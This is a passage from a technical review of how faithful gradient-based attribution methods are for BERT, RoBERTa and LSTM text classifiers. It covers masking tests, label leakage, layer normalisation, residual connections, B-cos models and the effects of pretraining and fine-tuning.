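| IMDB | 25.4 | 47.8 | 16.9 | 24.7 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 39.8 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 62.2 | 41.0 | 44.8 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.6 |
| Anemia | 18.2 | 62.1 | 8.8 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 52.1 | 49.2 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 91.8 | 53.4 | 87.9 | 26.1 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 76.0 | 48.2 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 96.3 | 48.1 | 92.0 | 42.0 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
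| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 97.3 | 22.4 | 101.2 | −27.9 | 100.9 | 97.0 |

All 24 gradient scores rose, although integrated gradients on IMDB rose by only 0.3 points. The gradient norm also beat random masking on the other eight datasets. Its lowest score was 36.8%, on a dataset of paraphrases. (Scores slightly above 100% are possible because performance can dip below its fully masked level.)

Both papers use a slightly different gradient norm from the one defined earlier. They differentiate with respect to the vocabulary entries, so each component of the vector is the dot product of the embedding gradient with one word's embedding. The norm therefore gives more weight to directions in which word embeddings are large, which could change some rankings.

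Madsen and colleagues conclude that ablation-based measures were consistently the most faithful. That is broadly true of signed leave-one-out, which scored 171% on SST. But signed scores have an advantage in erasure tests, and here they can take performance well below the fully masked level. Absolute leave-one-out is therefore a fairer comparison for the gradient norm, and the results are mixed. Absolute leave-one-out did better on SST and SNLI, the two were about level on the bAbI datasets, and the gradient norm did better on Anemia, by 62.1% to 49.2%. The norm was also ahead on IMDB, but with overlapping confidence intervals. Leave-one-out also did badly on long film reviews in the diagnostic study.

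Signed gradient times input scored −12.2% on SST, while its absolute version scored 23.5%, which supports the earlier suspicion that its signs are often wrong. But signed integrated gradients scored 105.6% on the same dataset. The two signed methods would give identical scores if the output changed linearly from zero vectors to the text, so RoBERTa must still be far from linear along that path after masked fine-tuning, even though its gradient norms identify useful words.

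In the planted-word tests, averaging gradients along this path made no difference in an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT. Masked fine-tuning may have changed how the model behaves along the path, but the two experiments also used different models and tests.

### Two explanations for the higher scores

Madsen and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did better partly because the new test doesn't leak the label. Their classifier learned from random masks, which contain no information about the label. Its weights stay fixed while more masks are added based on the attribution, so it can't learn that "bad" now indicates a positive review. Since leakage had pushed the old scores down, removing it would raise the scores even if the gradients were the same.

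They also suggest that masked fine-tuning makes the model more robust. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2020), who found that gradient methods behave better on robust image classifiers. A text classifier trained to handle missing words might benefit similarly.

Masked fine-tuning could improve the gradients by making the output change more gradually as words are removed, so that the slope at the original word better predicts the effect of masking it. But this isn't guaranteed, because the classifier is trained only on texts in which each word is either present or masked, and never on the vectors in between. It could give a good answer in both cases and still have a flat or misleading slope at the original word.

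Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning. They consider such a measurement invalid, because masked texts would be out of distribution for that model. This is a reasonable objection to the test, but it leaves the robustness explanation without a control. Their statement that robustness makes some gradient methods more faithful is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. (Planted words could provide a control, since that test doesn't require masking.)

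The Recursive ROAR scores can't serve as the control either. Only the first round of that test uses an ordinarily fine-tuned classifier, and the classifiers in later rounds are trained on masked texts. Unlike a fixed classifier, a retrained one can also learn to make better use of the remaining words, which would lower an attribution's Recursive ROAR score even without leakage.

The experiments also differed in smaller ways. For film-review sentences, the earlier one trained on 6,579 examples and measured F1, while the later one trained on 53,879 and measured accuracy. The earlier experiment used 50 steps for integrated gradients, and the later one used 20.

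The pattern of gains gives some support to the leakage explanation. The largest gains were on bAbI-3, where the leak was most visible. The gradient norm gained 63 points there, and integrated gradients gained 129. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* reports that leakage seems to affect real datasets less, and the norm gained only 14 points on SST and 12 on SNLI. Anemia fits this pattern less well, with a gain of 44 points. Hospital records contain a lot of redundant information, so the retrained classifiers may have had plenty of other evidence to use.

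On IMDB, the gradient norm gained 22 points, while integrated gradients barely changed. If masked fine-tuning had improved RoBERTa's gradients generally, integrated gradients should probably have gained too. But leakage doesn't obviously explain the difference either, so the difference is weak evidence for both explanations.

### Comparing masking scores between models

Two models' scores would not be directly comparable even on a test without leakage. *Robust Infidelity* shows this with a measure called fidelity. The test replaces tokens in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the prediction changes, and fidelity is 100% minus the average share of tokens replaced.

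On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers had almost the same F1 scores, 90.3 and 90.7, but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction never changed during masking on 86% of comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of comments were not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect a sensible reaction to missing words instead of a bad attribution. The paper recommends calling such measures "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

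Masked fine-tuning answers part of this objection, because the model has now been trained on masked texts. But masking can still affect two such models differently. Suppose an attribution ranks the tokens identically in two models, and masking the top 20% lowers performance to its fully masked level in both. Random masking has the same effect at 40% in the first model and at 80% in the second. The formula above gives scores of $(0.4-0.2)/0.4=50\%$ and $(0.8-0.2)/0.8=75\%$. The second model scores higher only because it is more robust to random masking, which is what masked fine-tuning trains a model to be.

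Madsen and colleagues warn against comparing the raw area between the curves across models and recommend the normalised score instead. The example shows that normalising isn't enough to make such comparisons reliable. Their comparisons between attributions within a single trained model are more reliable.

*Robust Infidelity* is also relevant to the robustness explanation. It cites a 2021 paper by Yoo and Qi which found that training a classifier on texts altered to fool it (adversarial training) seemed to increase faithfulness. To test this on a larger scale, *Robust Infidelity* trained 32 BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, one for each combination of base model, dataset and attack method. Half of each training set was altered texts.

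The paper found no consistent effect across datasets. On unaltered texts, though, its results follow a fairly clear pattern:

| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
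| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

Fidelity rose in all 16 classifiers trained on the two datasets of online comments, and stayed within four points of its old value in the other 16. If robustness generally made gradients more faithful, fidelity should have risen on SST-2 and the tweets as well. On the comments, three of the four original classifiers had almost never changed their predictions under masking. Adversarial training may simply have made them more likely to change their predictions.

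This is only weak evidence against the robustness explanation. By the paper's own argument, fidelity before and after adversarial training can't be compared, because the training produces a different model. The attacks also altered words and characters instead of masking them, and the paper didn't test the gradient norm.

### Erasing parts of a word's vector

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and changes what the test erases. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set random entries of each token's embedding to zero, and erase more of the tokens with higher scores:

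$$x_i' = x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(1-a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the token's attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e_i$ is a vector of zeros and ones. This version is for comprehensiveness, so a token with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its entries. For sufficiency, the test instead keeps each entry with probability $a_i$.

Zhao and Aletras applied this to BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, on four datasets. They checked how often each test gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. Across five attribution methods, soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time and ordinary comprehensiveness 39%. For gradient times input, the figures were 53% and 36%.

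These percentages are low for a test meant to identify good attributions. Ties may explain some of this, because the calculation counts only clear wins and treats any increase in the predicted class's probability as no change. The check also relies on real attributions being more faithful than random ones. That is doubtful for gradient times input in BERT, because signed scores did little better than random in the diagnostic study, so a test that ranked them above random attributions only half the time might be working correctly.

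Soft erasure resembles dropout, which is routinely used in training to set random values inside a network to zero, so its inputs may differ less from what the model was trained on than masked text does. But a highly scored word can still lose nearly all of its embedding, far more than dropout usually removes. The test also erases more when scores are higher, so an attribution that gives many words high scores erases more of the input than one that gives high scores to only a few, even if both rank the words identically.

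## Whether the transformer architecture explains the change

Masked fine-tuning changes a model's training but not its architecture. BERT and an LSTM differ in both, and Bastings and colleagues suggest that the architectural difference is one reason for their planted-word results. They hypothesize, but did not test, that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy.

### What a residual connection does to the gradient

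A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes $y=x+F(x)$, where $F$ is an attention step or a small feed-forward network. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=I+J_F$$

where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the added input. Backpropagation through a stack of $L$ blocks multiplies these matrices together:

$$(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_1)=I+\sum_{l}J_l+\text{products of two or more }J_l$$

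Without residual connections, only the product $J_L\cdots J_1$ would remain. The terms these connections add let part of the gradient reach the word embeddings after passing through one block or none.

Even when gradients in a deep network neither vanish nor explode, they can change almost at random between neighbouring inputs. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that in deep networks without residual connections, gradients look more like white noise as layers are added, and that residual connections greatly reduce the effect. If gradients changed this way, the slope at the original word would be a poor guide to the slope further along the path to its replacement, so the first-order estimate of an ablation would be poor too.

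That result concerns feed-forward networks built from rectifiers (units that output zero for negative inputs), whereas BERT is a transformer. BERT also lacks a clean identity path, because it applies layer normalisation after each residual addition. The derivative of a block is therefore $J_{\text{norm}}(I+J_F)$, and in the standard 12-layer model every gradient passes through 25 normalisations to reach the embeddings.

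GPT-2 and Llama normalise the input to $F$ instead and leave the added copy of $x$ untouched, so their identity path is cleaner than BERT's. Yet plain gradients did no better than random in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they fell below chance in half of Basu and Chakraborty's tests on decoders. Residual connections are therefore not enough to make plain gradients reliable, but the comparison can't rule out that they help, because these models also differ from BERT in size, training and task.

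### The LSTM's additive path

An LSTM has something similar. Its memory cell updates by addition:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much old and new content to keep. With the gates held fixed, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $f_t$. When $f_t$ is close to 1, this matrix is close to the identity. The LSTM's inventors included the additive path so that gradients would not vanish over many steps.

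The gradient fades with distance along this path. If the gate stays at 0.99, 82% of the gradient survives 20 steps and 13% survives 200. The LSTM's gradient norm did no worse on IMDB than on SST2 for any of the three planted rules, although fading could have hurt it on IMDB's long reviews.

A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that gradient times input identified every planted token in the LSTM, using the same gradient vectors as the gradient norm. If those vectors were mostly noise, their dot products with the embeddings should have been unreliable too.

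This objection doesn't rule out a narrower version of the hypothesis. If each of a gradient's $d$ components contains independent noise of size $s$, the noise adds about $ds^2$ to the gradient's squared length but changes its component along any one fixed direction by only about $s$. Noise could therefore make the norm unreliable in an LSTM while leaving gradient times input usable. This would explain why the norm does better in BERT, but not why gradient times input does so badly there.

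### Why layer normalisation cancels gradient times input

Layer normalisation offers an explanation for that failure. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a token's vector from each component and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and is tiny in BERT, so ignore it for now. Doubling $x$ doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction and leaves $z$ unchanged. If an output $f$ depends on $x$ only through $z$, then $f(\alpha x)=f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=1$ gives

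$$\nabla_x f(x)\cdot x=0$$

So the gradient is orthogonal to the input, and gradient times input is exactly zero. Adding the same number to every component of $x$ also leaves $z$ unchanged, so the gradient's components sum to zero.

For example, $x=(1,2,6)$ has mean 3 and normalises to about $(-0.926,-0.463,1.389)$. The gradient of the first normalised value is about $(0.176,-0.220,0.044)$. Its dot product with $x$ is $0.176-0.441+0.265=0$, but its length is 0.286. Gradient times input would therefore give $x$ a score of zero, as if it didn't matter, while the norm is correctly nonzero because changing $x$ can change the output. In BERT's 768 dimensions, normalisation removes only two directions from the gradient, so the norm loses little.

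This result is exact only for the vector that enters the normalisation. In BERT, that vector is the sum of a word embedding $w_i$, a position embedding $p_i$ and a segment embedding $s_i$, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text of a pair. BERT normalises the sum before doing anything else with it. The derivative with respect to $w_i$ is the same as the derivative with respect to the sum, so

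$$\nabla_{w_i} f\cdot w_i=-\nabla_{w_i} f\cdot(p_i+s_i)$$

Multiplying the gradient by the word embedding alone gives a nonzero score that is exactly the negative of the combined score for the position and segment embeddings.

A word's score can change sign even when the network receives the same vector and has the same output and gradient. Suppose that vector is $(1,2,6)$. If the word embedding is $(2,0,3)$ and the other two embeddings add up to $(-1,2,3)$, the word's score is 0.485. If the word embedding is $(0,2,3)$ and the other two add up to $(1,0,3)$, the score is $-0.309$.

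Both signs are correct, because setting the word embedding to zero lowers the first normalised value by 0.447 in the first case and raises it by 0.659 in the second. But zero is a strange replacement in BERT, because normalisation then rescales what is left to full size. The model receives a strong signal about position instead of a weak signal about the word. An LSTM without layer normalisation multiplies the word vector by a weight matrix and adds the result to other terms, so a shorter vector has a weaker direct influence. This may be why gradient times input worked so much better there.

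### What the cancellation explains in the planted-word tests

Averaging the gradient's components failed on BERT in all nine tests by Bastings and colleagues. If they took the gradient with respect to vectors that BERT had not yet normalised, the true average is zero for every token, and the rankings came from rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is longer, so a planted token would often rank at the top or the bottom. This is consistent with the precision scores, which were a little below one half. But averaging also did badly on the LSTM, with precision between 0.20 and 0.60, so normalisation can't be the only reason to avoid it.

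The cancellation might also explain why, on BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input. If the path shrinks the whole sum of embeddings towards zero, normalisation undoes the shrinking at every step. The output then stays constant, and the gradient a fraction $t$ of the way from zero to the real input is the original gradient divided by $t$. Every step would rank the words the same way, whether the calculation used 100 steps or 1,000, and whether it used probabilities or raw scores. The match would then be weak evidence against saturation, because saturation can't be detected on a path where the output never changes. In that case, though, gradient times input would itself be zero apart from the effects of $\varepsilon$ and rounding.

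If the path shrinks only the word embeddings, the position embeddings remain and the output does change. Madsen and colleagues differentiated with respect to vocabulary entries, which affects only the word embeddings. In their RoBERTa models, the two methods gave very different results. So the choice of vector could explain some of the disagreement between the two experiments.

Layer normalisation divides by the spread of each token's vector, so the gradient is larger for tokens whose summed embeddings have a small spread. A newly added token such as "zeroa" could have a small embedding because of how it was initialised. Its gradient norm would then be larger than other tokens' for a reason unrelated to the label, which could make the norm look like a better attribution method than it is.

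The cancellation is consistent with what Atanasova and colleagues found on ordinary text, where BERT's attributions improved when they stopped summing signed products. But their LSTM's attributions improved almost as much, so signed sums must have other problems too.

### Attention weights that depend on the words they weight

Ali and colleagues also reached the result about layer normalisation, by asking whether gradient times input is *conserved*, meaning that the scores entering a layer have the same total as the scores leaving it. Layer normalisation multiplies the total by $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\sigma^2)$, which is close to zero.

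Attention breaks conservation differently. An attention head outputs a weighted average $y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}x_i$, and the weights $p_{ij}$ also depend on the tokens. A token therefore affects the output through both its content and the weights, and the gradient combines the two effects. As a simplified example, if a number $x$ gets a weight equal to $x$, the output is $x^2$. Gradient times input is then $2x^2$, but replacing $x$ with zero lowers the output by only $x^2$. In a real head, the error depends on how the raw attention scores vary together with the token vectors, so it can overstate some heads' contributions and understate others'.

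Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants during the backward pass and then compute gradient times input as usual. They tested it by starting from texts made up entirely of unknown-word tokens, restoring the original words in order of their scores, and measuring the area under the curve for the probability of the correct class, where a higher value is better.

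| Score | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets (emotion) | Tweets (hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.659 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation divisor held constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both held constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

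Most of the improvement comes from the change to layer normalisation. Holding only the attention weights constant helps less, and on IMDB it makes the score slightly worse.

Ordinary gradient times input also does far better than random here, which seems to conflict with the planted-word results. However, Ali and colleagues computed scores for the vectors entering the first transformer layer, and the exact cancellation would not affect those vectors if BERT's initial normalisation had already been applied. Methods also score well on their test by finding enough evidence for the correct class, while the planted-word test requires them to rank one or two particular tokens first.

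These results don't show that LSTMs have better gradients. LSTM gates also multiply content by values that depend on the input. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which holding such gates constant improved LSTM attributions.

### Comparing the remedy with leave-one-out

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) directly compared several attributions with leave-one-out in fine-tuned BERT, which most of the earlier work had not done. They removed each token by masking it out of the attention step and recorded the change in the raw score. They focused on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs. One version, CP-LRP, uses Ali and colleagues' rule of holding attention weights constant, while another, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the weights.

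| Attribution | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, holding the weights constant more than doubled the correlation, with the largest gains in BERT's middle and later layers. You et al. blame the softmax, partly because it can make first-order estimates unreliable, as saturation does. The gain on IMDB was negligible, and they suggest this may be because words in longer texts are more correlated.

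They also identify a problem with rules that split relevance equally between two multiplied values. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, such a rule assigns the inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first pair first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the second pair. Replacing any one input with zero lowers the output by 24. Gradient times input also gives 24 for each input, because the product is linear in each, so this flaw doesn't affect plain gradients.

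The near-zero result for integrated gradients may be partly an artefact, because You et al. divided each text's scores by their sum before computing correlations. When a sum is negative, this reverses the sign of every score and can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. They didn't test the gradient norm or plain gradient times input.

A change to the backward pass can improve agreement with leave-one-out without improving results on an erasure test, which is another kind of ablation. On SST, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP did, and on IMDB both did about twice as well as leave-one-out.

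### Depth and the sign of an attribution

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether attributions have the right sign. For each input, they removed the feature with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction indicated by the score's sign. A mismatch counted as a violation.

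Adding layers to LSTM and convolutional classifiers with attention made violations more common for almost every method on two sentiment datasets. Violations were also more common in transformers than in simpler attention models, by 14 percentage points for attention weights multiplied by their gradients. But the transformers answered questions about images, while the simpler models also classified text, so task differences could explain some of that gap.

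The experiment on depth is better controlled and suggests that signs become less reliable as networks get deeper. This could contribute to the failure of signed scores in BERT, which has many more layers than a typical LSTM classifier. It has little bearing on the gradient norm, which has no sign. It also doesn't test the residual-connection hypothesis, because Liu and colleagues varied the number of layers but did not compare networks with and without residual connections.

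### Changing BERT's architecture

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, changed the model itself. They removed BERT's bias terms and the activation function in its classification head, and replaced each linear operation with

$$\hat w^{\top}x\,\big|\cos(x,\hat w)\big|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1. With $B=1.5$, the setting they used, an input that points in a different direction from the weights produces a weaker response than it would in an ordinary layer. They then fine-tuned the converted model on the task.

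The whole network now amounts to one matrix multiplication, $W(x)x$, where $W(x)$ depends on the input. Holding $W(x)$ constant gives each token's share of the prediction, and the shares add up to the output because there are no bias terms. This method extends Ali and colleagues' idea to the entire network.

The B-cos explanations had higher comprehensiveness than the best of six standard methods applied to conventional BERT, by an average of 14.6 points on three datasets. Comprehensiveness isn't a reliable way to compare different models, but Wang and colleagues also used a test that masks nothing. They joined texts from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell in the text from that class. Attention weights score 50% on this test because they are the same for every class. The B-cos explanations did best on two datasets, but on IMDB they scored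 70.3%, below the 71.3% for Shapley value sampling on conventional BERT.

Their results on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the score:

| Model | Score | Comprehensiveness | Positive attribution in the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional BERT | Gradient times input | 19.2 | 47.2% |
| Conventional BERT | $W(x)x$ | 44.9 | 70.2% |
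| B-cos BERT | Gradient times input | 44.9 | 53.6% |
| B-cos BERT | $W(x)x$ | 59.7 | 77.6% |

In the test without masking, switching from gradient times input to $W(x)x$ in conventional BERT improved the result by 23 points. Changing the model but keeping gradient times input improved it by only 6 points. Comprehensiveness rose by the same amount in both cases, but the second comparison is between two different models.

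Gradient times input stayed close to 50% in both models. Wang and colleagues attributed the prediction to the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings. If they took this sum before the first normalisation, gradient times input should be zero, leaving little more than rounding error, and a result close to 50% would be expected.

The B-cos model's improvement isn't purely due to its architecture either. Wang and colleagues also changed the loss function, and without that change comprehensiveness fell from 59.7 to 49.2, although the score on joined texts rose slightly. Converting the model to B-cos reduced accuracy on IMDB by about 4 percentage points.

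### Why architecture can't explain an effect of training

Layer normalisation is a good explanation for why the gradient norm works better than gradient times input in BERT. The explanation for the LSTM is weaker, because nothing in its architecture clearly accounts for why the gradient norm finds only one token of a planted pair.

The cancellation is just as exact in a BERT model with random weights as in a fine-tuned one, so it can't explain why gradients would become more faithful during fine-tuning, or why masked fine-tuning would give better results than ordinary fine-tuning. Residual connections can't explain these differences on their own either, since all these models have them. Training could change how much of the signal takes the residual path, but the cause would then be both training and architecture.

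In the B-cos experiments on joined IMDB reviews, a B-cos model trained on the task from random weights put 60.9% of the positive attribution in the correct review. The same architecture reached 70.4% when it started from BERT's pretrained weights, and 76.7% when it also had 20 more epochs of masked-language-model pretraining after conversion to B-cos.

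## Whether pretraining or ordinary fine-tuning explains the change

The B-cos comparison suggests that pretraining itself can improve explanations. In an ordinary BERT, pretraining might make gradients more faithful by making the network smoother, or by giving it a statistical model of text that its gradients reflect. Fine-tuning might help by tying the output to a few words, but it also makes the classifier more confident, which should make gradients less faithful.

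### Flat over the weights, curved over the inputs

*Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (Hao et al., 2019) compares the 24-layer BERT-large, fine-tuned on four tasks, with the same network trained on each task from random weights. It plots how the training loss changes as all the network's weights are moved along two directions. The low-loss region was wide and flat around the fine-tuned networks but narrow around those trained from scratch, so small changes to the weights raised the loss less after pretraining.

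The plots may exaggerate the contrast because one unit on each axis is the distance the weights moved during training. Fine-tuning probably moves them less, which would make a valley of the same width look wider. But Hao and colleagues also drew curves along a single direction with normalised axes, and the fine-tuned networks were flatter there too.

Gradient attributions need the output to have low curvature in the word vectors when the weights are fixed, which is different from low curvature in the weights. For example, suppose the earlier term $u(2-u)$ is multiplied by a last-layer weight $w$. The output $w\,u(2-u)$ is linear in $w$, so its curvature in $w$ is zero, but its curvature in $u$ is $-2w$. At $u=1$, the gradient with respect to $u$ is zero, even though removing the word by setting $u=0$ lowers the output by $w$.

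The two kinds of curvature match for one group of weights, the table of word embeddings. Shifting the row for "great" shifts the input vector wherever "great" appears, so if the word appears once in a text, the output's curvature over that row equals its curvature over that word's vector. But Hao and colleagues moved all of BERT-large's weights together, along two directions out of about 345 million, so their plots show little about any single row.

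The loss can also be flat because the classifier is nearly certain of the right label for every training text. Its loss is then close to zero and barely changes, even if its raw score curves sharply. Wider valleys in the loss are therefore compatible with the idea that pretraining improves gradients, but they are weak evidence for it.

### Gradients that the predictions leave open

A classifier's predictions don't determine its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this for classifiers that compute one raw score per class and convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every class score:

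$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},\qquad \nabla_x\big(f_i+g\big)=\nabla_x f_i+\nabla_x g$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, but it adds $\nabla_x g$ to every score's gradient. If $g$ is very sensitive to the vector for "the", then "the" gets a high gradient norm for every class, even though it has no more influence on the label than before.

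Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score also affects ablation. If leave-one-out is measured on raw scores, the effect of removing token $i$ changes by $g(x)-g(x_{\setminus i})$. Gradients and ablation could then agree closely because both reflect $g$, which has nothing to do with the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy instead. Taking the difference between two class scores also removes $g$.

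The planted-word tests by Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem because their classifiers pass a single raw score through a sigmoid, $p=\sigma(f)$. The sigmoid always rises with $f$, so adding any nonzero amount to $f$ changes the probability. A shared function therefore can't explain why their BERT and LSTM results differ.

But a sigmoid doesn't completely determine the gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss, and the same method works on a raw score. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the output changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10.

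For text, predictions constrain gradients even less. A classifier only receives vectors from its embedding table, but its gradient depends on its output at nearby vectors, which correspond to no word. Two classifiers could therefore give identical outputs for every possible text and still have different gradients.

Researchers can deliberately change a model's gradient attributions while keeping its predictions nearly the same. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes doing this by merging a text classifier with a second network that draws the attributions towards the first token or towards common words such as "the". Integrated gradients were least affected, probably because they depend on the output along a whole path.

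Ordinary BERT classifiers are not trained to have misleading gradients. But a classifier can predict well without having informative gradients, so something else about its training or architecture must make them informative.

### Could predicting masked words supply a model of the data?

Srinivas and Fleuret propose that gradients are informative when a classifier contains an implicit model of its data. They treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of seeing input $x$ together with class $i$. If the classes are equally common, it follows that

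$$\nabla_x f_i(x)=\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x\mid i)$$

where $p_\theta(x\mid i)$ is the model's implicit probability for inputs of class $i$. The gradient then points towards more typical examples of the class. If this implicit distribution resembles the real one, the gradient should highlight features that matter in real data.

The experiment used image classifiers with 18 layers. An extra training term called score matching pulled the implicit distribution towards the real one, and a reversed version pushed it away. The experiment then measured how well each network kept its accuracy after the pixels with the smallest gradients were removed. The score-matched network did better than the ordinary one, and the network trained with the reversed term did worst.

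A plain penalty on the length of the gradient worked about as well as score matching. It also seemed to improve the implicit data model more. A separate classifier recognised 80% of the images generated from the network trained with the penalty, compared with 73% for score matching and 59% for the ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret can't explain this. Perhaps smoothness is what matters, and the better data model is a by-product.

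They also found that gradients from the two regularised networks identified pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. Gradients can therefore do well on an erasure test by reflecting what matters in images generally, even when they come from a different network, so a good score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the network being tested.

Masked-language-model pretraining might give BERT such a data model for text, because predicting a hidden word requires learning which words are probable in a given context. Score matching is also known to be related to denoising, in which a network learns to remove random noise, and masking is a crude form of noise. But the connection to BERT's gradients is conjecture. Srinivas and Fleuret worked only with images, and they leave open why ordinary training would produce a good implicit data model.

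There are also reasons to doubt the pretraining explanation. BERT predicts words through an output layer that fine-tuning replaces with a new classification layer, and the new class scores need not behave like probabilities of texts.

A classifier with a single sigmoid has even less room for a data model. By Bayes' rule, its raw score corresponds to

$$f(x)=\log p(x\mid 1)-\log p(x\mid 0)+\text{constant}$$

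so anything that makes a text equally probable under both classes cancels. A general model of English would leave no trace in this score. If pretraining is the reason why the gradient norm found planted words in BERT, it must have worked in another way, perhaps by making the lower layers smoother or by separating useful features before fine-tuning began.

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

Hao and colleagues also examined where BERT-large stores what it learns in fine-tuning. They restored one third of the layers at a time to their pretrained weights and measured accuracy again.

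| Dataset | Fine-tuned | Lowest 8 layers restored | Middle 8 restored | Top 8 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs, 3 classes) | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE (sentence pairs, 2 classes) | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Undoing the changes to the lowest layers cost at most 2.2 percentage points, while undoing the changes to the top layers reduced accuracy on MNLI to chance. This matters for gradients because of the chain rule. If $h$ is the output of the lower layers, then

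$$\nabla_{x_i}f=J_i^{\top}\,\nabla_h f$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to token $i$'s embedding. Fine-tuning mainly changes $\nabla_h f$, which determines what the classifier looks for in $h$. If the lower layers stay close to their pretrained state, $J_i$ is mostly a product of pretraining, and so is any smoothness it has. The table supports this only indirectly, because a network can keep its accuracy while its gradients change.

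Fine-tuning could also make gradients agree more with ablation by making the output depend on fewer words. If the classifier ignores a word, the word's gradient and leave-one-out effect are both zero, however nonlinear the output is in the other words. If a sentiment classifier learns to ignore most of a review, the two measures will agree on most of its words, even if they disagree on "great" and "superb".

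The planted-word tests make it unlikely that concentration alone explains the change. Only one or two tokens determined the label in those texts, yet the gradient norm still missed one of the two tokens in many planted pairs in the LSTM.

### Rising confidence and saturation

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps rewarding a classifier for becoming more certain of the labels. For a sigmoid classifier, the gradient of the probability is

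$$\nabla_x p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_x f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.24 at 60% confidence to 0.0099 at 99%. This shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of words within a text, so Bastings and colleagues got the same precision for the gradient norm whether they took gradients of raw scores or of probabilities.

Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can change the ranking. If fine-tuning pushes attention weights towards 0 or 1, gradients should become less faithful during fine-tuning. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradients of the loss are also close to zero for confident predictions, so random noise left over from training can easily dominate them.

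Hao and colleagues' results suggest that saturation should be worse with pretraining. Their fine-tuned networks tended to reach a lower training loss than those trained from scratch, even though the latter trained for more epochs. A lower loss usually means more confidence in the training labels. If pretrained models have better gradients, pretraining must improve them in some other way that outweighs the added saturation.

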